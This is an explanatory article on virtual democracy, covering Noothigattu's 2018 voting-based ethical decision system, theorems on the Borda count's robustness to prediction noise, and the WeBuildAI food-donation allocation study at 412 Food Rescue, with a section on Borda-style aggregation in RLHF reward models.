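# Ritesh Noothigattu on virtual democracy: voting with predicted preferences and the WeBuildAI food-donation study

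## What is virtual democracy, and what was Noothigattu's part in it?

Virtual democracy is a way of automating decisions that a group of people would otherwise vote on. Researchers ask each member of the group about some example cases and fit a statistical model to that person's answers. When a new case comes up, software uses the models to predict how everyone would rank the options and counts the predictions as votes. Ritesh Noothigattu, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, was first author of the 2018 paper that laid out the method and a coauthor of two 2019 papers that applied it to a local food charity.

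The charity, 412 Food Rescue, gets calls from grocery stores with food about to expire. For each donation, a dispatcher chooses which of several hundred organisations, such as food pantries and shelters, will get the food, and a volunteer drives it there. Sending it to the nearest pantry spares the volunteer a long trip, but a pantry across town may serve poorer people. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) report in *WeBuildAI* that each dispatcher handles more than 100 donations on a busy day.

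In principle the donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff could settle each case by voting, since all of them have a stake in the answer. In practice nobody has time to rank several hundred organisations a hundred times a day, least of all while the food is going off. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, describe a way round this in three steps:

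1. Collect answers on example cases. These are usually pairwise comparisons: the voter reads descriptions of two options and picks one.
2. Learn a voter model for each person from those answers. The model scores options by their features (how far away a pantry is, say, or when it last received food), so it can also rank options that the person has never seen.
3. When a real case arises, predict each person's ranking of the options at hand, and combine the predicted rankings with a voting rule.

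Kahng and colleagues treat the models as a substitute for consulting the people themselves, which the charity would ideally do every time. The method therefore works to the extent that it reaches the decision a real vote would have reached.

### Rankings, profiles and voting rules

The third step relies on three concepts from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences. A ranking is one voter's ordering of the options from best to worst. A preference profile is the collection of all the voters' rankings. A voting rule is a procedure that turns a preference profile into a single collective ranking.

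The most important voting rule here is the Borda count. If there are m options, a voter gives m − k points to the option in position k, so with three options the top one earns 2 points, the middle one 1 and the last one 0. The rule adds up each option's points from all voters and ranks the options by their totals. Lee and colleagues give an example with two voters. The first ranks the options a, b, c and the second ranks them b, c, a. Option a earns 2 + 0 = 2 points, b earns 1 + 2 = 3, and c earns 0 + 1 = 1, so the collective ranking is b, a, c.

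Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes. Suppose three voters rank the options a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. Under the Borda count, b wins with 7 points to a's 6 and c's 2. But three of the five voters prefer a to both b and c, so any rule that follows the majority between each pair of options puts a first. Option b does better under the Borda count because no voter ranks it last, while the majority rule doesn't count how far down a voter places the loser of each pair. If a and b are food pantries, the choice of rule decides which one gets the delivery.

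Kenneth Arrow's 1951 work showed that no voting rule has every property one would want. So anyone who builds a virtual democracy has to choose a rule and defend the choice, unless the rules all give the same result. In the 2018 paper they do, for a special reason.

### The 2018 system

A 2017 position paper by Conitzer and colleagues had already raised the possibility of letting models of people vote. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) turned the idea into a working system in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, which they posted in September 2017 and published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence the next year. They argued that ethicists have never agreed on principles precise enough to program into a machine, but that a machine can still make ethical decisions by aggregating people's opinions about particular dilemmas.

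The dilemmas came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In one example, the car can spare either pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a female doctor and a cat, or its passengers, including an elderly man and a girl. Each session has 13 choices. The dataset held 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

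The authors described each option by 23 numbers, such as how many people of each type would die and whether they were crossing legally. Call this list of numbers x. A voter model is a matching list of weights, β, and the option's typical utility to that voter is the weighted sum β·x. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds random variation: the utility that a voter acts on is a draw from a normal distribution centred on β·x, with variance ½. (This makes it a random utility model, of a type known as Thurstone–Mosteller.) The probability that the voter prefers option x to option z is then

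Φ(β·(x − z)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the two weighted sums are equal, the choice is a coin toss. If x is ahead by 1, the voter picks it about 84% of the time. For each person, the algorithm finds the weights that make that person's recorded answers most probable, a calculation simple enough to repeat 1.3 million times.

A car whose brakes have failed has only a fraction of a second to decide, too little to consult 1.3 million voter models. Noothigattu and his coauthors therefore departed from the three steps above by merging the individual models into one summary model in advance. They wanted the summary model to reproduce the average of all the voters' predicted rankings as closely as possible, but found no straightforward way to compute such a model. They matched the average utilities instead, and proved that the best way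 to do this is to use the plain average of everyone's weights. In an emergency, the software only has to compute one weighted sum per option and choose the option with the highest sum.

Under the summary model, the option with the highest weighted sum always wins or ties for first place, whether one uses the Borda count, plurality (most first places wins) or most other standard voting rules. The model still implies a preference profile, because its random variation produces different rankings with different probabilities, and one can read those probabilities as shares of a population. Suppose option a has a higher weighted sum than option b. If one takes any ranking with a above b and swaps only those two, the new ranking is never more common than the original. Noothigattu and his coauthors call this relation swap-dominance. They prove that a voting rule with two mild properties cannot then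 pick b as a winner without also picking a. The rule must be monotonic, meaning roughly that moving an option up in the voters' rankings never hurts it, and neutral, meaning that it treats all options alike whatever their names.

This theorem applies only to the profile that the summary model generates, and real electorates need not look like that. The voting rules agree in the 2018 system because of the averaging. In the five-voter example, three voters rank the options a, b, c and none rank them b, a, c, which favours a. But two voters rank them b, c, a and none rank them a, c, b, which favours b. Neither a nor b swap-dominates the other, so the rules can give different results, as they did.

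Averaging can also change which option wins. Suppose there are three voters and a single feature, which option x has and option z lacks. Two voters give the feature a weight of 1, so each would choose x about 84% of the time. The third gives it a weight of −3 and would almost never choose x. The average weight is −⅓, so the summary model picks z. If the three models voted separately, x would get about 56% of the vote. The size of a weight reflects how consistently a person chooses, so one very consistent voter outweighs two less consistent ones. A later paper, *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examines whether the averaging step is unfair or open to strategic answers.

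Such reversals were rare on the Moral Machine data. Noothigattu and colleagues generated 3,000 test cases and compared the summary model's choice with the Borda winner among rankings sampled from the individual models. The two matched in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. Merging the models therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, at least for this population and these dilemmas.

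The 98.2% figure does not measure how well the individual models captured people's preferences. Nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen together, so Noothigattu and his coauthors could test the learning step only on simulated voters, whose true weights they had set themselves. With 20 simulated voters and 20 features, the learned models produced the right winner 74.6% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 88.2% after 100. The Moral Machine visitors had answered only about 14 comparisons each, for models with 23 weights, and the coauthors concede that this may be too few. They expected much of the noise from careless or ill-informed answers to cancel out across so many people. That is reasonable for random errors, but it would not remove a bias that most visitors share. They also doubted whether some of the features, such as gender and profession, should affect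 who lives and who dies. They called the implementation a proof of concept and meant it for cases that no technical solution or legal rule had been able to settle.

### From 1.3 million voters to a few dozen

The two 2019 papers moved the method from hypothetical car crashes to real food donations. Noothigattu's role in them is harder to single out. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, lists its five authors alphabetically, with Noothigattu third, so the order doesn't show who did what. *WeBuildAI*, published in the proceedings of CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work, has eleven authors, with Min Kyung Lee first and Noothigattu eighth. The theorems and findings in these papers are the joint work of the two groups. Noothigattu was the first of seven authors on the 2018 paper, and the bibliography dblp lists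 one work by Noothigattu alone, a 2021 Carnegie Mellon thesis called *Machine Learning and Multiagent Preferences*.

Ariel Procaccia, a specialist in social choice, is the last author of the 2018 paper and a coauthor of both later ones. In a Harvard lecture, *Social Choice and AI*, Procaccia (2026) still teaches virtual democracy as data collection, learning and aggregation, with the food charity as the worked example. His outline of the framework leaves out the merging step.

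The charity does not need to merge its voters' models, because it has a few dozen voters at most and a dispatcher can wait while a computer runs that many models. Kahng and colleagues therefore keep every model separate and have each one rank the recipient organisations whenever a donation comes in. This avoids the loss of accuracy from merging, which they say may be significant. It also means that if the volunteers care about distance and the pantries care about need, both views are counted separately.

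Without a summary model, the voting rules are not guaranteed to agree, so the choice of rule matters again. A disagreement like the one in the five-voter example can arise with any donation. Virtual democracy also has to work with a noisy profile of predicted rankings instead of the true preference profile, the rankings that people actually cast in an ordinary election. With hundreds of organisations to rank, practically every prediction will put some of them in the wrong order. Kahng and colleagues therefore propose choosing a rule that is likely to give the same result on the noisy profile as on the true one, and their theorems support the Borda count.

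## Which voting rule still works when predicted preferences are wrong?

Kahng and colleagues call a voting rule robust if prediction errors are unlikely to change its result. They proved that the Borda count is robust for options whose scores are far enough apart. They also proved that every pairwise-majority consistent rule can fail, even when the majorities are large. (These rules follow the majority between each pair of options whenever the majorities form no cycle.)

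### A model of prediction error

Proofs about errors need a model of how errors arise. Kahng and colleagues chose the Mallows model, a probability distribution over rankings that dates from 1957. It starts from a central ranking σ*. The distance d(σ, σ*) between σ* and another ranking σ is the number of pairs of options that the two rankings order differently. The probability of σ is

Pr(σ | σ*) = φ^d(σ, σ*) / Z,

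where φ is a number between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra pair in the wrong order multiplies the probability by φ. With three options and φ = 0.5, the central ranking comes up 38% of the time and its exact reverse about 5%. If φ is close to 0, the central ranking comes up almost every time. At φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely.

Researchers normally use the Mallows model when there is one correct ranking that each voter perceives imperfectly. There is no correct ranking of food pantries, so Kahng and coauthors gave each voter a separate Mallows distribution, centred on that voter's own true ranking. A draw from this distribution represents the voter model's predicted ranking. Voters can then really disagree, and the noise represents only the learning algorithm's mistakes. Kahng and coauthors concede that the Mallows model fits many of its usual applications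 poorly, but they think it suits this one because voter models learn from pairwise comparisons and the Mallows model measures error by counting the pairs ranked in the wrong order.

Nobody can observe φ directly. What one can measure is β, the share of pairwise comparisons that a voter model predicts correctly, which was about 0.9 for the food charity. But 90% accuracy means little unless one knows how hard the comparisons were. Telling someone's favourite pantry from their 200th choice is easy, and telling it from their second choice is not. The paper therefore adds a parameter κ, and treats the measured accuracy as if every comparison had been between a voter's top option and the option in position κ. This isn't meant to be realistic. The idea is that some value of κ will match the real data, so a result that holds for every κ will hold for the real data too. The exact relation is

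β = κ/(1 − φ^κ) − (κ − 1)/(1 − φ^(κ−1)).

The coauthors found no formula that gives φ in terms of β and κ, so they proved an upper bound instead:

φ ≤ ((1 − β)/β)^(1/(2κ − 1)).

For β = 0.9, the bound is about 0.48 at κ = 2 and 0.89 at κ = 10. The bound is loose, since the exact relation gives smaller values of φ. At κ = 2 it reduces to β = 1/(1 + φ), so φ = 1/9, or about 0.11. At κ = 10, solving the exact relation numerically gives φ of about 0.71. An accuracy of 90% is therefore compatible with very little noise or a great deal, depending on κ, which the paper does not estimate.

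### Why large Borda gaps survive

Theorem 1 applies when voters rank option x at least 2s positions above option x′ on average in the true profile, which gives x at least 2s more Borda points per voter. If s is at least Tκ log κ, the Borda count on the noisy profile still ranks x above x′ with probability at least 1 − ε^n, where n is the number of voters and T is a constant that depends only on β and ε. This holds for any β above ½ and any ε above 0. With ε = 0.5 and 20 voters, the chance of a reversal is below one in a million.

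The proof works by limiting how far an option's average score can drift:

1. In one voter's predicted ranking, the chance that a given option lands s or more places too low is at most φ^s/(1 − φ). The same limit applies to landing too high.
2. For the option's average score to fall by s, its drops across all voters must add up to ns. Since the errors are independent, one can multiply their probabilities and add up the ways of dividing the total drop among the voters. The result is at most (2e(n + ns − 1)/(n − 1) · φ^s/(1 − φ))^n.
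3. Two options that start 2s apart can change places only if x falls by at least s or x′ rises by at least s. The chance of a reversal is therefore at most twice the expression in step 2.
4. Substituting the upper bound on φ shows that a gap of order κ log κ is enough.

Voter models can make many individual mistakes without changing the outcome, because reversing it requires many models to all rank the same option too high or all rank it too low.

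The paper gives no value for T, but step 2 indicates its rough size. The expression guarantees nothing until the part inside the outer brackets falls below 1. With many voters, β = 0.9 and κ = 10, that requires an average gap of about 35 places using the exact φ, or about 140 using the paper's bound. (Both figures are calculated from the formula and do not appear in the paper.) Among several hundred recipient organisations, many pairs are that far apart, but the leading candidates for a donation probably aren't. The theorem is therefore more useful for ruling out a terrible choice than for ensuring that the best organisation comes first.

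Since the theorem is about large numbers of voters, Kahng and colleagues also simulated elections with 100 voters and 40 options. They drew each voter's true ranking from a Mallows distribution around one ranking with probability p, and otherwise from one around its exact reverse. They used p = 1, 0.7 and 0.5, and φ from 0.1 to 0.9. They then added Mallows noise with the same φ to the rankings and counted how often the Borda count reversed each pair of options.

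With p = 1, no pair flipped at φ = 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. At φ = 0.4, fewer than 1% of even the closest pairs flipped, while at φ = 0.9 the closest pairs flipped about half the time. In every setting, the error rate fell quickly as the Borda gap grew. Few pairs flipped at low φ partly because voters nearly agree with each other when p = 1. When p = 0.5, the two opposed groups of voters cancel each other out and leave many options almost tied, and the closest pairs flipped up to about 40% of the time even at φ = 0.4.

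The simulated noise also came from the Mallows model, so these results can't show whether real voter models err in the way the theorem assumes. The theorem requires errors that are unbiased and independent between voters. If all the voter models lack a feature that people care about, such as whether a pantry has a refrigerator, they will misplace the same pantries in the same direction, and adding voters won't correct the error.

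The theorem also assumes the same φ for everyone. If some people's preferences are harder to predict, the noise weakens their votes more. With three options, noise at φ = 0.5 shrinks the expected point differences in a voter's ranking to 43% of their true size, compared with 88% at φ = 1/9. Stakeholders whose preferences are less predictable could therefore have about half the influence of the others.

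A different kind of error arises if the people who trained the models do not represent everyone affected. Qiu (2024) proves in *Representative Social Choice* that a scoring rule applied to a random sample of preferences comes close to the best achievable score for the whole population. The sample must grow with the number of separate decisions and the number of options in each.

### How noise can reverse a majority

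Theorem 2 is a negative result for every pairwise-majority consistent rule, including the Kemeny rule, Copeland's method, ranked pairs and Schulze's method. For any φ between 0 and 1, any number of options from three up, and enough voters, there is a true profile in which every majority is large and the majorities form no cycle. The noisy version of that profile will almost certainly produce a different majority ranking, also without a cycle.

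The proof builds such a profile from two groups of voters. The larger group ranks an option x* first and x1 second. The smaller group ranks x1 first and x* last. Voter models often swap x* and x1 for the larger group, which ranks them next to each other, but rarely for the smaller group, which ranks them far apart. The noise therefore takes more votes from x* than from x1.

This example is not from the paper. Let φ = 0.5, and suppose that 55% of voters rank the options x*, x1, x2 and 45% rank them x1, x2, x*. A model for a voter in the larger group puts x* above x1 with probability 1/(1 + φ), or 66.7%. The probability is 23.8% for a voter in the smaller group. The expected share of predicted rankings with x* above x1 is then 0.55 × 66.7% + 0.45 × 23.8% = 47.4%, so the majority switches from x* to x1.

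| | True profile | Expected after noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer x* to x1 | 55% | 47.4% |
| Prefer x* to x2 | 55% | 56.9% |
| Prefer x1 to x2 | 100% | 66.7% |
| Borda points per voter, x* | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Borda points per voter, x1 | 1.45 | 1.19 |
| Borda points per voter, x2 | 0.45 | 0.76 |

A bigger electorate makes the problem worse. x1 overtakes x* about two-thirds of the time with 100 voters and about 96% of the time with 1,000. Given these three options and this level of noise, the same thing happens to any majority below 61%. With many options, majorities of up to 75% can flip.

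The Borda count ranks x1 first both before and after the noise. With three options, Mallows noise shrinks all the gaps between average Borda scores by the same factor, so on average it doesn't change their order. With four or more options, the shrinkage is slightly uneven, and very small gaps can reverse. Both rules return x1, x*, x2 on the noisy profile and differ only on the true one. The Borda count is stable here because it already ranked x1 above x* on the true profile, even though 55% prefer x* to x1.

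The two theorems are also not fully comparable, because Theorem 1 covers every profile with a large enough Borda gap, while Theorem 2 needs only one bad profile for each setting. The simulations did not include any majority-based rule. Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, compared the rules by giving voters random rankings and then replacing some of the votes with new random ones. With three candidates and 1% of votes replaced, the winner changed in 6.6% of elections under the Borda count, 7.1% under the Kemeny rule and 11.7% under Copeland's method. With 10% replaced, it changed in 21.4%, 21.5% and 24.3%. The Borda count therefore did better than both other rules on these ordinary random profiles, but its lead over the Kemeny rule was tiny.

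Heilman conjectures that the Borda count is the most stable rule among those that give every candidate an equal chance, limit each voter's influence, and never elect a candidate who loses to every other one head to head. The proof so far covers only three candidates and very heavy noise. Noothigattu and his coauthors expect Theorem 1 to extend to other scoring rules whose points fall with every position. They preferred the Borda count partly because it is practical and easy to explain.

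### Should a rule override the majority?

Robustness can't be the only reason for choosing a rule. A rule that ignored the votes and ranked the pantries alphabetically would be perfectly robust. So anyone choosing the Borda count also needs a reason to think it gives the right result when applied to the voters' true preferences.

One reason is that it finds compromises. In the worked example, everyone ranks x1 first or second, while 45% of voters rank x* last. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, a later paper by Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, gives another reason. Scoring rules are separable, meaning that if two groups of voters each rank a above b, the combined electorate does too. That is attractive for a charity whose voters include distinct groups such as donors and volunteers. No scoring rule is pairwise-majority consistent, so using one means giving up that property,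 but the paper argues that following the majority is not always desirable.

The same paper shows that the learning step can contradict the majority before any voting takes place. Suppose a beats b by 3 comparisons to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The majority ranking is a, b, c, but fitting the Thurstone–Mosteller model to these data puts b first, because b's lopsided win over c raises its estimated utility above a's. The 2018 system and the food study both used this model.

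Another argument concerns welfare. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues, 2023) builds on a result by Boutilier and colleagues, which assumes that voters' utilities for the options are independent draws from one distribution. Under that assumption, the rule that maximises expected total utility is a scoring rule that gives each position the utility a voter would typically get from the option placed there. If the distribution is uniform, those values are evenly spaced and the rule is the Borda count, so x1 is the better choice in the example. When the distribution is unknown, the paper proposes binomial voting, which with four options gives 15, 11, 5 and 1 points. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the expected welfare from binomial voting is at least the best achievable expected welfare multiplied by half the median utility.

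This depends heavily on the independence assumption, though. Without x2 in the example, 55% of voters prefer x* to x1, so the Borda count and the majority rules all choose x*. In expectation they still do after the noise, with 51.7% of voters preferring x*. x1 wins the three-way Borda contest only because it gets points for beating x2. If x1 and x2 are nearly identical pantries on the same street, a voter's utilities for them are not independent, and the extra points for x1 are undeserved. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) discuss this weakness as the problem of clones in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. One remedy is to give less weight to options that have many near-duplicates, but someone has to decide how similar two options must be to count as duplicates.

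### The Borda count in language-model training

Halpern and coauthors are interested in clones because the Borda count appears in chatbot training, although no one chose it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model that gives each response a score r. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. The standard reward model is a random utility model called Bradley–Terry, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response z is a logistic function of r(y) − r(z).

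Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when annotators disagree, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score. The best fit makes each response's predicted average win rate against the alternatives match its actual one, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank responses by win rate. This is the same as ranking them by Borda count, because a response's Borda count is its average win rate rescaled.

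Borda-style aggregation does not directly account for how strongly people feel. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, while the poorer minority badly needs the information. The fitted reward model steers the chatbot away from the subject. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that the Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences, which applies to a food charity's stakeholders as much as to annotators.

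They also tested a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. A reward model trained on all of it preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half. When they estimated a range of scores for each response and judged it by the low end, the figure fell from 25.1% to 13.4%.

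Halpern and colleagues report a worst-case analysis that is less favourable to the Borda count than Theorem 1 is. It assumes that each annotator makes one comparison, and that annotators choose more consistently when the difference in utility is larger. When choices are very consistent, the response with the highest Borda count can lose at least about twice as much welfare as the best possible method does. That majority-based method picks the response that beats all others head to head if there is one, and otherwise randomises. The Borda count's advantage therefore depends on which errors matter most and how loss is defined.

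Using a single simple model for everyone causes further problems. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied reward models that score each response by a weighted sum of its features, as the voter models of 2018 did. They proved that one such model, fitted to everyone's comparisons by the usual methods, can rank b above a even though everyone prefers a. It can also contradict the majority preferences when those are consistent with one another. No model of this form can reproduce the Borda count in all cases. They designed an alternative fitting method that respects both unanimous and majority preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that violates these two requirements less often than the standard fit.

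Virtual democracy avoids the unanimity problem if it keeps the voter models separate, as the food charity's system does. If every predicted ranking places option a above option b, then option a earns more Borda points from every voter and finishes higher.

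## How did a food charity's stakeholders build models that vote for them?

Keeping the voter models separate helps only if each model ranks organisations roughly as the person it represents would. Lee and colleagues spent a year building such models with people from 412 Food Rescue. Participants trained one model by answering questions, wrote a second by hand, chose between the two, and then tried out the finished system.

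The charity emailed its contacts to find participants for the study, and its own dispatching staff also joined. The 23 participants were three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteer drivers and six donors. A married couple who shared a model counted as one of the drivers. Fifteen of the 23 finished every session. The other eight left early because their jobs or schedules changed, but the final system still uses their models.

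The people who eat the food had no models of their own, and staff at the recipient organisations stood in for them. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these clients, and that clients know little about how deliveries work because pantries don't usually tell them where the food comes from.

### The questions and the learned model

Clients did have some say earlier. For *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo had interviewed donors, drivers, pantry staff and pantry clients about what a fair allocation would be. They showed people three simple schemes: send the food to the nearest organisation, pick one at random, or pick at random but give needier organisations better odds. The charity's manager thought a mix of choosing by distance and favouring need in a random draw was fairest.

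From the factors that came up in those interviews, the WeBuildAI researchers kept the ones that people mentioned most and that had reliable data:

- travel time from the donor
- the number of clients the organisation serves each month
- poverty rate, median income and access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood
- weeks since the organisation's last donation, and its total donations over the past three months
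- whether the donation is a common type, such as bread, or a less common one, such as meat

The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation, which might hint at the clients' race, age or gender. The list also omits how fast an organisation can hand out food, although interviewees had called this important.

In the first session, each participant spent an hour making 40 to 50 pairwise comparisons while thinking aloud. For each one, a web application generated two organisations with random values for these factors, and the participant chose which should get the donation. Thirteen people later answered another 50 to 100 questions to update their models.

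The learned model is the Thurstone–Mosteller model from the 2018 system, with one β (the list of weights) per person. Utility here means how much good the participant thinks a delivery would do, not what the participant gets out of it. As before, the model predicts that someone will choose organisation x over organisation z with probability Φ(β·(x − z)). As Procaccia explains, training looks for the β that makes the person's answers most probable. That is the β that maximises

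Σ log Φ(β·(chosen − rejected)),

where the sum runs over all the person's answers.

Suppose a driver's weights are −3 for travel time and 2 for poverty rate, with both factors rescaled so that 60 minutes and 60% each count as 1. A pantry 15 minutes away in an area with 20% poverty scores −0.75 + 0.67 = −0.08. A pantry 30 minutes away with 50% poverty scores −1.5 + 1.67 = 0.17. The second pantry is ahead by 0.25, so the model predicts that the driver would choose it about 60% of the time. To vote, the model simply ranks all the organisations by their scores. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

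Lee and colleagues also tried the Plackett–Luce model, which draws utilities from a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one, and several methods that don't use utilities, including decision trees. They chose the linear Thurstone–Mosteller model because it performed well and was easy to explain. For people who said the type of donation mattered, they trained two models, one for common donations and one for the rest. This halved each model's training data but made the predictions more accurate.

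### Writing a rule by hand

In the second session, participants wrote a scoring rule. They assigned points to different values of each factor, tested the rule on three to five comparisons, and adjusted it. Unlike a linear model, such a rule can give 10 points to medium-sized organisations and none to small or large ones, or count travel time only once it passes half an hour.

Before the third session, each participant answered the same 50 new comparisons. A researcher then showed the participant graphs of both models, labelled only "Model X" and "Model Y", and went through every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Of the 15 people who got this far, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

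Many of the ten who preferred their learned model had built it last, so it matched their latest thinking. That makes the ten-to-five split weak evidence that learning from comparisons is the better method. Four of the five who preferred their own rule said it weighed the right factors and ignored the others. Some learned models included patterns that their owners rejected, such as favouring larger organisations.

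### How accurate were the models?

Lee and colleagues report accuracy on the 50 new comparisons for 14 people. The learned models averaged 83% and the hand-written rules 78%. With so few people, a gap of that size could easily be chance, and the researchers draw no general conclusion from it. Individual learned models ranged from 94% down to 56%. The lowest score, for a driver's model, was 28 out of 50, which is hard to tell from guessing.

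Kahng and colleagues put the models' accuracy at about 0.9 in their paper on voting rules, without saying which people or questions the figure comes from. Seven of the 14 learned models reached 0.9, but the average would have been only 0.86 even if everyone had chosen the more accurate of their two models. For the eight people who left early, the learned models averaged 0.82 on answers held back from training.

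The difference matters for Theorem 1, which protects an option's lead only if its Borda gap is large enough. With many voters and κ = 10, the formula behind the theorem requires a gap of about 35 places at an accuracy of 0.9 and about 53 at 0.83.

Accuracy also differed between groups, with the learned models averaging 0.92 for the two employees with reported scores and 0.77 for the five drivers. Since noise weakens a vote, the drivers would have lost influence only because they were harder to predict. The second model, based on written rules, could correct much of this. For the two drivers with the least accurate learned models, at 0.56 and 0.68, the written rules scored 0.80 and 0.88.

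### Do the errors cancel out?

Theorem 1 also assumes that errors are unbiased and independent between voters, which is probably false for errors about an organisation's size. Several participants, including some of the charity's own employees, gave most weight to medium-sized organisations. A linear model can only favour larger organisations, favour smaller ones, or ignore size. Given three pantries that are identical except for size, it will never put the middle one alone in first place. If many voters want it there, their models will all underrate it.

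Lee and colleagues tried to fix this by adding the square of each factor to the model. The new models captured the shape of people's preferences better but predicted their answers slightly worse, probably because they had twice as many weights to learn from the same 40 to 150 comparisons per person. With so little data, the simpler model was a reasonable choice. Its flaw probably had little effect, since most participants gave size a low priority compared with other factors.

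Missing factors may do more harm. The voter models all leave out how fast a pantry hands out food, so every model will overrate a slow pantry when the donation is about to spoil.

### Three employees with 46% of the vote

All but one of the participants who discussed how to weight the groups thought some should count for more than others. Thirteen of 15 gave the most weight to the charity's staff, who run the operation and see all of it. Fourteen of 15, including the donors themselves, put donors last or tied for last, because donors' part in the process ends once the food leaves the building. The researchers averaged the proposed weights.

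To apply the weights, the researchers gave each group a share of 100 votes and split it evenly among the group's models. Each employee's model therefore gets 46/3 votes, or about 15.

| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

One employee's model counts as much as the models of five recipient organisations combined. Because each group's share is fixed, recruiting more pantries would leave their combined share at 24% and reduce the share each one gets.

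Copying a vote also copies its errors. If every model's errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the weighted average is the variance of a single model's error multiplied by the sum of the squared vote shares. That sum is about 0.086 for these weights and 0.083 (1/12) for 12 voters with equal shares, so the 23 weighted models average out noise about as well as 12 equally weighted ones would. The two employees with reported scores had accurate learned models, which helps, but a mistaken assumption in one employee's model has about eight times as much effect on the result as the same mistake in a donor's.

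The process for setting the weights was fair in that people from every group took part and largely agreed. But the weights give more influence to people who know more about the operation, regardless of how much they stand to lose. Pantry clients have the most at stake, yet they are represented only through the recipient organisations' 24%.

### What the dispatcher sees

When a donation comes in, the system takes about five seconds to rank the organisations and show the top twelve to a dispatcher, who decides where the food goes. The researchers built the screen that displays this list into the charity's existing software.

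Each recommendation comes with three explanations. The screen highlights any factor on which the organisation is in the top 10%, such as a very high poverty rate. It shows the organisation's Borda score next to the highest possible score, which it would get if every model ranked it first. It also shows how each of the four groups ranked it on average.

The group rankings and the voting weights are enough to work out the Borda score. Suppose there are 300 organisations, and one of them has an average rank of 10 among staff, 40 among recipients, 20 among volunteers and 30 among donors. Its weighted average rank is

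0.46 × 10 + 0.24 × 40 + 0.19 × 20 + 0.11 × 30 = 21.3,

so it earns 300 − 21.3 = 278.7 points per vote, out of a possible 299. A dispatcher can see at a glance that the staff like this option much more than the recipients do.

A list of twelve suits a method that is better at separating good options from bad ones than at finding the best. If noise swaps the third and seventh organisations, the dispatcher still sees both. The dispatcher may also have information that the models don't include, and one employee gave the example of an organisation that loves peaches and bakes them into pies.

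The list of twelve options gives the dispatcher a lot of room to override the vote, and dispatchers belong to the group that already has the most votes. The list often left out every group's first choice, since the Borda count favours options that all groups rank fairly high. Seven participants asked for the screen to show those first choices too.

### Do people's answers show what they value?

One participant, R2, who directed a shelter and food pantry centre, chose a hand-written rule over a learned model, even though the model correctly predicted 90% of R2's answers to new pairwise comparisons and the rule only 76%. R2 thought that a policy should follow from principles, and that a series of case-by-case reactions doesn't amount to a policy. More accuracy data can't settle this, because accuracy here measures how well a model predicts those same case-by-case reactions.

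An employee, F3, had the opposite reaction to a similar conflict. The comparisons reminded F3 of daily work, so the learned model gave travel time a lot of weight. When writing a rule, F3 thought about ideals and gave more points for low income and high poverty. F3 liked the ideal version but chose the learned model, believing that travel time and the date of the last donation matter most in practice. Both sets of answers were sincere, and F3's model has about 15% of the vote, so how the researchers asked the question could change who gets food.

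People can also give different answers to the same question at different times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked online participants which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants made 60 comparisons per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with six comparisons repeated throughout. In the larger of the two experiments, which had 52 participants, people hardly ever changed their answers to the three easy repeated comparisons, but they departed from their usual answers to the three contested ones 12% to 14% of the time. They took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, which suggests that carelessness wasn't the reason. They changed their answers most often when a model of their preferences gave the two patients similar scores.

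If someone gives the same answer 86% of the time, no model can predict that answer correctly more than 86% of the time. Some of the errors in the food study may therefore come from the participants rather than the learning method. Lee and colleagues noticed that learned models tended to be inaccurate for people who said they had applied their rules inconsistently.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people. For a simulated person who always followed one fixed rule, the figure was 89%. So 60 answers are too few to model even a perfectly consistent voter exactly, and real voters are also inconsistent. The food charity's first session had only 40 to 50 questions. The people in the kidney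 study had nothing at stake, though, and Boerstler and colleagues accept that doctors or patients might be inconsistent to a different degree or for different reasons.

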